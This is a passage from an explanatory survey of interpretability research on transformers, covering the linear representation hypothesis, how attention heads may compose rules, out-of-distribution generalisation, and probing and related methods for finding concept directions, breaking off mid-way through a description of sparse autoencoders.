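# Linear representations of concepts and composed rules in language model hidden states

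## The claims, and the parts of a transformer they concern

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Nearly all such models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each word or fragment in the text as a vector (a list of numbers) and changes that vector layer by layer. The vector for a word or fragment after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

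Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has produced two linked claims about hidden states. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts such as "fruit" or "past tense" correspond to directions in the space of possible hidden states. The newer claim, about operations, comes from *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024), which proposes that attention heads, the components that move information between words, carry out rules such as copying by passing intermediate results through a shared subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions). On this account, models succeed on inputs unlike their training data by combining operations in this way.

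### One prompt through a transformer

The prompt "The orchard sells fresh apple" could continue with "juice" or "pie". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers. At this stage, "apple" has the same vector as it would in a sentence about telephones. The model must also represent word order. The original transformer adds a position vector to each embedding, while many later models instead apply a position-dependent rotation to the vectors that attention compares.

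The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector already there:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{feedforward}(x)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A block adds a vector to the stream, and any later block can read that vector unless a block in between has cancelled it by adding its negative.

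Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. In the orchard prompt, a head could carry information from "orchard" to the position of "apple", so that the hidden state there comes to reflect the fruit and not the company. An attention block contains many heads working in parallel, and the block's output is the sum of theirs. For one head, the output at position *t* is

$$\text{head}(x)_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

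Here $x_s$ is the hidden state at position *s*, and $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are matrices the model learns in training. The product $x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s$ is a score for how well position *s* matches position *t*. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0 at three positions give the first position a weight of about 0.79, and the other two split the rest equally. The sum includes only the current and earlier positions, so that the model cannot use the text it is predicting.

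The QK circuit, the part with $W_{QK}$, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit, the part with $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes to the residual stream. The letters stand for query, key, output and value, the names of four thinner matrices that engineers use in practice. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how multiplying these matrices in pairs gives $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$.

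Elhage and colleagues stress that the tokens a head attends to are separable from the information it moves. Two heads could both attend from "apple" to "orchard" while one moves information about fruit and the other about grammar. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of attention, since attention patterns are easy to plot but the vector a head moves has no coordinates with obvious names. A plot makes the QK half look more transparent than it is, though, because it shows that "apple" attends to "orchard" but not which property of the two hidden states produced the match. Ferrando and colleagues add that attention weights alone ignore the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a tiny vector moves very little.

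The rank of these matrices matters for the claim about rules. Both $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are *d* by *d*, but each is a product of thinner matrices with inner dimension $d_h$, so a head can read from and write to only $d_h$-dimensional subspaces of the stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, $d_h$ is often 64 or 128, while *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Two heads can therefore easily use parts of the stream that do not overlap, so that neither affects the other. A later head can use what an earlier head wrote only if the subspace it reads from overlaps with the subspace the earlier head writes to.

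The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number (a common one sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe each neuron, or unit between the two matrices, as a pattern detector paired with a vector. The better the hidden state fits the pattern, the more of the vector the block adds. Elhage and colleagues left these blocks out of most of their analysis because they had much less success understanding them, and they call the omission a major weakness. Song and colleagues also left them out of the small model they trained, so the most detailed accounts of composition concern attention alone.

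After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final hidden state is a sum, the score for "pie" is also a sum, with one term for the original embedding and one for each head and feed-forward block. A head's term measures only its direct contribution to the score, but a head may matter mainly because it changes what later heads do. Transformers also rescale the vectors before each block, so the score splits into these terms only if one treats that scale as fixed.

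### Concepts as directions

In this literature, a concept is any property or entity that a text can involve, such as being female, the superlative or the Golden Gate Bridge. A concept direction is a direction in hidden-state space along which one concept varies. The further a hidden state lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. For example, Song and colleagues write the word "apple" as a weighted sum of concept vectors, with coefficients of 0.22 for "mobile&IT", 0.16 for "fruit", 0.11 for "organism", 0.09 for "dessert" and 0.42 for a remainder labelled "other".

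They present this sum as a decomposition of the hidden state for "apple", but Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, gave the same numbers as an example about word embeddings, the older kind of vector that stays the same in every sentence. Several groups had already split word embeddings into parts this way, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) included "apple" among their examples in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*. They worked mostly with GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors computed from how often words occur near each other.

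Zhang and colleagues use dictionary learning, which searches for a large set of factor vectors such that every word vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them, with no negative coefficients. The algorithm doesn't name the factors, so a person labels each one by looking at the words with the largest coefficients on it. For the factor labeled "mobile&IT", the list begins ipad, iphone, ios, itunes, apple. They identified somewhat over nine-tenths of the factors and could not identify the rest.

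The coefficients in the apple sum add up to exactly 1. Since the factors have length 1 and the word vectors have an average length of about 7.2, the coefficients look like shares of a total, not literal multipliers. The largest share goes to "other", which covers everything outside the major factors. Song and colleagues suggest that it may contain grammatical and positional information. The example illustrates a linear decomposition but leaves a large part of the vector unexplained. Arithmetic with the factors is better evidence that they capture something. When Zhang and colleagues added four times the "female" factor to the vector for "king", the nearest word was "queen". When they added four times the "superlative" factor to "good", the nearest word was "best".

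A static vector for "apple" is the same in every sentence, so its sum includes both "fruit" and "mobile&IT". A hidden state can depend on the sentence, so if the hypothesis carries over to transformers, the "fruit" share should grow in the orchard prompt and the "mobile&IT" share should shrink. Yun and colleagues proposed this extension and tested it on BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. One of their factors responded to "left" as a verb. At the input, the average coefficient on that factor was the same whether "left" was a verb or not. By the fourth layer, the coefficient alone nearly separated the two uses, and a classifier that used only this coefficient scored 96.5 on a standard accuracy measure, against 96.3 for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. This result covers only one word, but the apple example would need to show the same behaviour.

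The transformer's structure also gives a reason to look for directions instead of single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically. Nothing in the stream itself therefore makes a single coordinate, such as coordinate 17, more meaningful than a mixture of coordinates.

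### Rules as operations that heads perform

A rule is an operation that gives the output for any suitable input. "Repeat what followed this token before" is a rule, so "A B C … A B" is followed by "C", whatever A, B and C are. A set of concept directions can mark a token as a fruit or a verb, but it does not amount to such a rule, because copying has to work on tokens that have nothing in common. Memorising every case is also impractical, since even the 64-token vocabulary in Song and colleagues' copying experiment allows 64<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, different segments of ten tokens.

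Composition means using the output of one operation as the input of another, written g(f(x)). To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, you first find the country (f) and then its capital (g), so the intermediate answer f(x) is "France". A transformer can do this in a single pass because an early block can add f(x) to the residual stream and a later block can read it. When both blocks are attention heads, the earlier head's output can change where the later head attends, what information it moves, or both.

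Song and colleagues make a more specific claim, the common bridge representation hypothesis. They propose that for a task that needs composition, the relevant early heads all write into one low-dimensional subspace and the relevant later heads all read from it. They present this as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis, but either could be true without the other. A model could encode every concept as a direction and still apply its rules mainly in the feed-forward blocks. Heads could also pass results through a shared subspace in which no direction matches anything a person could name. Song and colleagues call their hypothesis a conjecture and allow that other mechanisms for composition may exist.

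In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Given "tennis is sport, oak is plant, horse is animal, fern is", a capable model continues with "plant", although the prompt doesn't state the task. Chain-of-thought means intermediate reasoning steps that the model writes out before its answer. One question in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, asks how many logs Jerry gets from 8 pines at 80 logs each, 3 maples at 60 and 4 walnuts at 100. The worked solution gives 640, 180 and 400 before their sum, 1220. Written steps matter for the study of composition because once a model has written "640", attention heads can copy it from the text. Without written steps, the model has to produce the intermediate answer and use it within its hidden states, in a fixed number of layers.

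### Three kinds of novelty

Out-of-distribution generalisation means success on test inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs. The term covers situations that place different demands on a model, so experiments on one do not establish how well the model generalises in the others.

The mildest case is applying a known rule to new content. Anyone who can complete "Anna and Tom had dinner, and Anna passed the salt to" can also complete "#& and @% had dinner, and #& passed the salt to". Song and colleagues built tests like this by replacing names and labels with arbitrary symbols. This case also includes longer or larger problems. In *OMEGA*, a set of generated mathematics problems, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) train models to count the rectangles inside an octagon and test them on a twelve-sided figure.

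Combining known rules in a new way is more demanding. In another pair of tasks from Sun and colleagues, a model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, $x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1$ and $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$. The answer is their shared factor, $x^2 + 1$, and to find it the model has to combine two skills it practised separately.

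*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies a new rule, off-by-one addition. Every sum in the prompt is one too high, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5", so the answer to "3+3=" should be 7. Sun and colleagues have a related but different category, in which the known method becomes impractical and the model has to find another strategy by itself. Their training problems ask how many words one can form from a few letters, which can be solved by listing cases. The test asks how many words of length *n* one can form from three letters with *n* − 1 copies of each, where it is far easier to count all 3<sup>*n*</sup> strings and subtract the three that use only one letter.

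These distinctions show up in results, though an average can hide them. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models, they saw notable gains on harder cases of a familiar problem, limited gains on combinations, and little or no improvement on problems that required a new strategy.

The borders between these categories are not sharp. Off-by-one addition is a new rule when taken as a whole, but it is also a new combination of ordinary addition and "add one". Ye and colleagues found evidence that the model they examined treats it roughly as a combination, with several attention heads each supplying part of the "+1". Whether a task counts as a new rule therefore depends partly on which rules the model already has, which researchers cannot tell from its behaviour alone. They may also be unsure whether a task is new to the model at all. With a large pretrained model, they usually argue that a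 prompt full of odd symbols is unlikely to have occurred in training. They can be sure only if they train the model themselves on data they generated.

### Why the parts matter

Elhage and colleagues motivate their work by noting that developers and users keep discovering abilities, some of them harmful, in models that are years old. Testing can cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. If a small number of reusable parts produces a model's behaviour on novel inputs, inspecting those parts could help predict what the model will do on untested inputs. In a modest example, Ye and colleagues found that the mechanism behind off-by-one addition also operates in base-8 arithmetic and in multiple-choice questions with shifted answer labels, tasks that seem unrelated.

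Such a prediction depends on finding a part with a recognisable function, and on the model using that part even when the input changes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, read the evidence as showing that models develop compact circuits for general principles, but that these circuits operate alongside memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts. A model may therefore contain a sound circuit for addition and still produce a particular sum from memory or by a shortcut.

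## What it means to represent a concept linearly

The apple sum treats each concept as a vector that contributes to the hidden state. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts this idea in its barest form. A hidden state *h* encodes concepts $C_1, \dots, C_n$, each concept has a vector of its own, and the hidden state is their sum:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{emb}(C_i)$$

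The formula doesn't establish how many of a model's concepts it applies to, or how to recognise the vector for a given concept. It also doesn't establish whether the vector used to detect a concept is the same one that changes the model's output.

### Strong and weak versions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the hypothesis by stating that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. "Feature" is a common word for a concept in this literature, and activation space is the space of possible hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The survey adopts Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong reading of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, and a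 weak reading, in which some are.

A single counterexample refutes the strong claim, and Lee and colleagues list several, including transformers that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat the circle as compatible with linearity because it lies in a plane, which is a subspace. The circle therefore rules out the claim that each concept has a single direction, but not a version that allows subspaces of several dimensions.

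The weak claim, by contrast, is hard to refute, because a concept that turns out not to have a direction may simply not be one of the "some". Favourable results also give the claim little support, because each covers one concept in one model. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of gender. One tested whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", and the other examined gender bias in sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question. A direction that represents gender in one study needn't represent it in the other. Results also depend on the test data. The GloVe word vectors from the apple example scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

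### Three senses of "linear"

Researchers use "linear representation" in different senses, even when discussing one concept in one model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

In the subspace sense, a concept is linear if the differences between the vectors of counterfactual pairs all lie along one line. Counterfactual pairs are words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". In the measurement sense, a concept is linear if a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates gives its value, for example the log-odds that the next word is French rather than English. In the intervention sense, a concept is linear if adding a fixed vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output. For example, after "He is the", adding a vector for gender would make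 "queen" more likely than "king" without changing the output's language.

It isn't obvious that a concept which is linear in one sense is linear in the others. Park and colleagues connect them through the last step of the model, where a softmax turns scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final hidden state for the context *x*, and $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token *y*, the part of the last matrix that produces that token's score. Dividing one probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

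$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^{\top}\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

Suppose the unembedding vectors of every male–female word pair differ by a positive multiple of one vector, $\gamma_W$. Then the log-odds for each pair is the same multiple of $\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma_W$, so one linear function of the hidden state $\lambda(x)$ measures the concept for every pair.

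To intervene on a concept, we add a vector $\delta$ to the hidden state. This changes the log-odds above by $\delta^{\top}(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, so $\delta$ needs a positive inner product with $\gamma_W$ to raise them. It should also leave unrelated concepts unchanged. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. Gender and language are an example, because a word for a woman can be English or French. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, likewise requires that adding any positive multiple of the vector raise the probability of the concept without changing the probability of any causally separable concept.

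You might expect to get such a vector by reusing $\gamma_W$ itself. The difficulty is that ordinary angles between unembedding vectors are partly arbitrary. Take any invertible matrix *A*, replace every $\gamma(y)$ by $A\gamma(y)$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$, and all the products stay the same. So do all the probabilities, which are the only thing the training objective scores. Park and colleagues therefore choose a different inner product, meaning a different rule for lengths and angles, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular:

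$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^{\top} M v, \qquad \langle \gamma_W, \gamma_Z\rangle_C = 0 \ \text{ if } W \text{ and } Z \text{ are causally separable}$$

They call this the causal inner product. In practice they set $M = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying by $M$ converts $\gamma_W$, the direction that measures the concept, into $\lambda_W = M\gamma_W$, the vector to add to the hidden state to change the concept. Adding $\lambda_W$ changes the log-odds of a male–female pair by a multiple of $\gamma_W^{\top}M\gamma_W$, which is positive. For a separable concept *Z*, the change is a multiple of $\gamma_Z^{\top}M\gamma_W$, which is zero.

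Park and colleagues estimate $\gamma_W$ by averaging the differences over many pairs and rescaling the result. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the findings, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B had directions for gender, plurals, translation and the relation between a country and its capital, among others, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

The method needs pairs of single tokens, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept like truthfulness has no such pairs. A pair can also differ in more than one concept. "King" and "queen" are different chess pieces as well as people of different genders, so averaging over many pairs helps only if the pairs don't share an unwanted difference. Park, Choe and colleagues later extended the theory in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts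 in Large Language Models* (2025) to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 related concepts.

### Right angles are cheap in high dimensions

The theory predicts that causally separable concepts will be perpendicular under the causal inner product, and Park and colleagues found that they nearly are in LLaMA-2. But almost any two directions in a space with LLaMA-2 7B's 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a standard bound for unit vectors in *d* dimensions whose coordinates have equal size and random signs. The probability that two of them have a cosine larger than $\mu$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance that two such vectors have a cosine larger than 0.1 in absolute value is below three in a billion.

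Golechha and colleagues make this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, arguing that the reported orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. The causal inner product can add to the effect because using the inverse covariance whitens the space, rescaling it so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Lee and colleagues recount that Golechha's group showed whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability.

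A later test on hierarchies has a similar weakness. Park and colleagues found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", but that this does not hold for random vectors. Replacing the vector for "animal" with a random vector *r* gives the inner product $(v_{\text{mammal}} - r)^{\top} r$. Since $v_{\text{mammal}}^{\top} r$ is close to zero, the result is close to $-\lVert r\rVert^2$, which is never zero. The random vectors would therefore fail the test whether or not the model had learned anything about animals.

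The derivation from the softmax still holds, but measured right angles between concept directions are weak evidence for it. Parallel differences are stronger evidence, because the difference from "king" to "queen" would almost never align with the difference from "man" to "woman" by chance in 4,096 dimensions.

### Why training might produce directions

Park and colleagues work out what follows if counterfactual pairs share a direction. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why the pairs would share one. In their simplified model of language, concepts are yes-or-no variables. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some of them, such as royalty, and leaves gender open. Gender then takes a value with some probability, and the full set of values determines the next token, "king" or "queen". Every combination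 of values has its own token, so each concept has pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept.

Their first theorem concerns contexts that do not determine a concept's value. Suppose the model gives the same odds of female to male in all such contexts, whatever the values of the other concepts. By the softmax formula, the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" must then have the same inner product with each of these hidden states as the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man". The two difference vectors therefore have the same projection onto the space that these hidden states span, and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it.

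The condition holds if concepts are independent of each other in the training text. In real text they aren't. For example, the odds of "he" versus "she" are different after a sentence about a general than after one about a nurse. Jiang and colleagues call the requirement stringent. They also found linear structure in simulations with randomly generated dependencies between concepts, which suggested that the structure had another cause.

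The second theorem covers contexts that determine the concept's value. After a context that is clearly about a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax can't output exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the score for "queen" further above the score for "king". After a context about a man, it pushes the other way. The difference vector for each pair thus solves a small classification problem, in which it must have a large positive product with the "female" hidden state and a large negative product with the "male" one. On problems of this type, gradient descent converges to the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. That direction is unique and the problem is the same for every pair, so the cosine between any two difference vectors tends to 1.

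The proof holds the hidden states fixed and considers only the part of the training objective that concerns one concept, but a real model's hidden states change throughout training. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) also fixes the context vectors, and proves that gradient descent makes the difference in score between any two tokens that can follow a context equal to their log-odds. This supports the assumption that models learn the right odds, but not the assumption that these odds are the same in every context.

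Other researchers ask about identifiability, that is, whether the data determine what a model's internal vectors must look like. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts to depend on each other in any way, and they don't require that each combination has its own token. Their result is

$$\lambda(x) \approx K\,\big[\log p(c \mid x)\big]_{c} + b$$

The bracket lists the log-probability of each combination *c* of concept values after the text *x*. *K* is a fixed matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. If two contexts differ only in gender, roughly only the log-probabilities for gender change. For a two-valued concept, the difference between the hidden states then lies along one direction. The same matrix *K* also accounts for linear measurement and intervention.

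The result assumes an ideal predictor, which has learned the true next-token probabilities, and a vocabulary varied enough for its vectors to span the space. The approximation is good only when the text nearly determines the concepts, and two further conditions limit how much the concept probabilities can vary between reference tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 two-valued concepts from Park and colleagues. For each concept, they computed a difference vector and trained a linear classifier. They then took the dot product of every difference vector with every classifier's weight vector. In models from the LLaMA, Pythia and DeepSeek families, the resulting table was close to the identity matrix, with values near 1 for a concept and its own classifier and near 0 elsewhere. Much of that pattern would probably appear even if the theorem did not hold. Unrelated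 directions have dot products near 0 in any high-dimensional space, and a classifier that separates two groups tends to point along the difference between them.

*All or None* (2024) examines whether a linear property of one model must also hold in every model that outputs the same probabilities. Under suitable conditions, either all such models have the property or none do. Linearity would then depend on the probabilities a model has learned, not on the particular training run.

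### Proofs about the last layer, directions in the middle

The proofs of Park, Jiang and Liu all start from the softmax formula, in which $\lambda(x)$ is the hidden state that the model multiplies by its last matrix. Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs guarantee nothing about earlier layers. Yet experimenters usually find the clearest directions in the middle of a model. In one study of refusal, truthfulness and four other behaviours in a 28-layer model, both measurement and intervention worked best at the 15th layer. By contrast, reported non-linear representations come most often from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

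Each block only adds to the residual stream, so a direction present at layer 15 can persist to the end. But later blocks also take that direction as input and transform it non-linearly, so its effect on the output depends on what those blocks compute, which the softmax formula doesn't describe.

*Toy Models of Superposition* contains an argument that applies to middle layers. A typical layer begins with a linear step, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, while a feature in another format would take more than one. This explains why directions would be useful to a model, but doesn't prove that training produces them.

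### A displacement is not a probe

A displacement is a step in hidden-state space, such as the average hidden state for French text minus the average for English. A probe is a set of weights *w* that measures a concept in a hidden state *h* by computing $w^{\top}h$. A computer stores both as lists of *d* numbers, and researchers often compare them by cosine similarity or add a probe's weights to a hidden state as if they were a displacement. Yao and colleagues argue that the two are different mathematical objects because their numbers change differently when you describe the same space in new coordinates.

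Let the new coordinates be $h' = Ah$, where *A* is any invertible matrix. A displacement *v* becomes $v' = Av$. For a probe to give the same readings as before, its weights must become $w' = A^{-\top}w$. Take a two-dimensional space and let *A* double the first coordinate, so $A = \text{diag}(2,1)$. Start with a displacement and a probe that are equal, $v = w = (1,1)$. Then

$$v' = (2,\,1), \qquad w' = (0.5,\,1)$$

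The probe's response to the displacement is still 2, since it was $1 + 1 = 2$ before and is $0.5 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 2$ now. But the cosine between the probe and the displacement has fallen from 1 to $2/(\sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{1.25}) = 0.8$. The two vectors were identical and are now about 37 degrees apart, although the represented concept has not changed.

Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for converting probes into displacements that gives consistent results under all such changes is the one that turns every probe into zero. An inner product gives a consistent conversion only if the allowed changes are limited to rotations and reflections. Uniform rescaling can also be allowed if only the direction of the displacement matters, not its length. The causal inner product is one such inner product, and it uses the matrix *M* to convert differences between unembedding vectors, which act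 as probes on the hidden state, into displacements.

In a standard attention head, you can stretch the queries along one direction and shrink the keys along it by the same factor without changing any output. This changes the cosines between keys, so those cosines depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. This particular rescaling doesn't change the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out any claim about angles there.

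Only some claims about linear representations depend on the choice of inner product. Any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the dimension of a subspace and whether one subspace contains another. Angles are preserved only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and lengths only under rotations and reflections. For the bridge subspace that Song and colleagues propose, an exact overlap between the subspace early heads write to and the one later heads read from would hold in any coordinates. If the two only nearly overlap, the angle between them depends on the inner product.

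Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its angles are facts about that model. But they reply that if the angles could differ in a model with the same outputs, a finding about them applies only to that training run until someone shows that other runs give the same result.

### How many features fit

A hidden state with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* features if their directions must all be perpendicular. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference stays small if only a few features are active at once. This seems plausible for language, since a sentence about an orchard involves only a few of the topics a text could cover.

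Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the hidden state is $h = Az$, where *z* lists the values of *m* features and the columns of *A* are their directions. Linear accessibility means that a probe for each feature recovers its value from *h* to within an error $\varepsilon$. At most *k* features are active in any one text.

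If you allow non-linear decoding, earlier results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering long but mostly empty lists from a few measurements, show that about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that

$$d = O_{\varepsilon}\!\left(k^2 \log m\right) \ \text{suffices, and} \quad d = \Omega_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \ \text{is necessary}$$

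The required dimension *d* grows with $k^2$ because active features interfere with one another. To keep the total error within $\varepsilon$ when *k* features are active, the cosines between directions must stay below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions achieve this once *d* is around $k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$.

By their formula, a million features with ten active at a time need roughly 23,000 dimensions to keep the error below 0.5, which is low enough to tell a feature that is off from one that is fully on. Doubling the dimensions raises the capacity to about a trillion features. Doubling the number of active features instead quadruples the dimensions needed. These figures allow for the worst case, in which all the interference adds up in the same direction. They describe what a layer could hold and don't show what it learns in training.

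The same analysis shows that a feature's direction and its probe can be quite different. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still recover both features perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues construct extreme cases in which a feature's direction and probe are nearly perpendicular, while the directions of different features almost coincide. These arrangements need long vectors, because if directions and probes all have length 1 and the error is tiny, each probe must nearly match its feature's direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

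### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues conclude that asking whether the linear representation hypothesis is true is not a well-defined question. They propose a form that fixes a model, a location in it, a feature and a distribution of texts *D*, and that separates two claims. The first is about formation, whether the feature is present in linear form. It holds if some matrix *W* and vector *b* satisfy

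$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\ f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here *h(x)* is the hidden state at the chosen location, *f(x)* is the true value of the feature, and $\ell$ measures the error. The second claim, about use, holds if altering the hidden state in a specified way changes the output as changing the feature itself would.

For "apple", the formation claim might be that after layer 15 of LLaMA-2 7B, on a given set of English sentences, a linear formula distinguishes the fruit from the company with at most 5% errors. If no linear formula does this, the claim is false, whether or not "apple" was one of the intended features. The claim can also be true even if the later layers don't use that direction. A researcher would test use by shifting the hidden state towards "company" and checking whether "pie" becomes less likely as the next word. Park and colleagues' theorem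 can't replace either test, because it concerns vectors built from pairs of tokens at the final layer.

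## Finding concept directions by measuring hidden states

Suppose you want to test whether a direction at layer 15 separates "apple" the fruit from Apple the company. You run a few hundred sentences containing the word through the model and save the hidden state at that word each time. Researchers commonly use four methods to turn the saved vectors into directions. Linear probes and differences of means need a label for every sentence, here "fruit" or "company". Principal components and sparse autoencoders can work without labels, but researchers then have to work out what the directions mean.

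### Four methods

A linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. The usual version is logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{company} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An optimiser adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. You then check accuracy on sentences the optimiser hasn't seen. The method assumes that a flat boundary separates the two classes, and *w* is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. For a quantity such as latitude, the weighted sum predicts the number directly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also uses a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin, and a small neural network, which can fit curved boundaries.

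A difference of means needs no optimiser. You average the hidden states of the company sentences, average those of the fruit sentences, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{\text{company}} - \mu_{\text{fruit}}$$

This assumes that differences unrelated to the concept average out. If the company sentences are also longer, *v* includes sentence length. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* proposes a variant for prompts that come in contrasting pairs. It divides each pair's difference vector by its norm before adding the vectors up, so that a single pair with a large difference can't dominate the result.

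Principal component analysis looks for the direction along which the hidden states vary most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(v^{\top}(h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

Principal component analysis subtracts the average hidden state $\bar h$, finds the direction of greatest variation, then finds the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to it, and so on. The first component matches your concept only if the concept causes more variation than anything else, and something else can easily cause more. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) usually read the hidden states of true and false statements at the full stop. When they read them at the last word instead, the leading components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

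*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find a concept direction using pairs of contrasting prompts. The method takes the difference between the hidden states for the two prompts in each pair, which cancels much of what the prompts share, and applies principal component analysis to many such differences. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average of the differences. If every difference runs from "fruit" to "company", that average is the direction you want, and the subtraction removes it. Varying the order within the pairs or skipping the subtraction avoids this problem.

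A sparse autoencoder does the same job as the dictionary learning that split "apple" into factors, but with a small neural network. An encoder matrix *E* turns the hidden state into *m* activations, where *m* is usually much larger than *d*, and sets the negative ones to zero. A decoder matrix *D* then tries to rebuild the hidden state as a sum of its columns, each multiplied by one activation. Training minimises

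$$\sum_i \lVert h_i - D a_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i\rVert_0, \qquad a_i = \text{ReLU}(E h_i)$$

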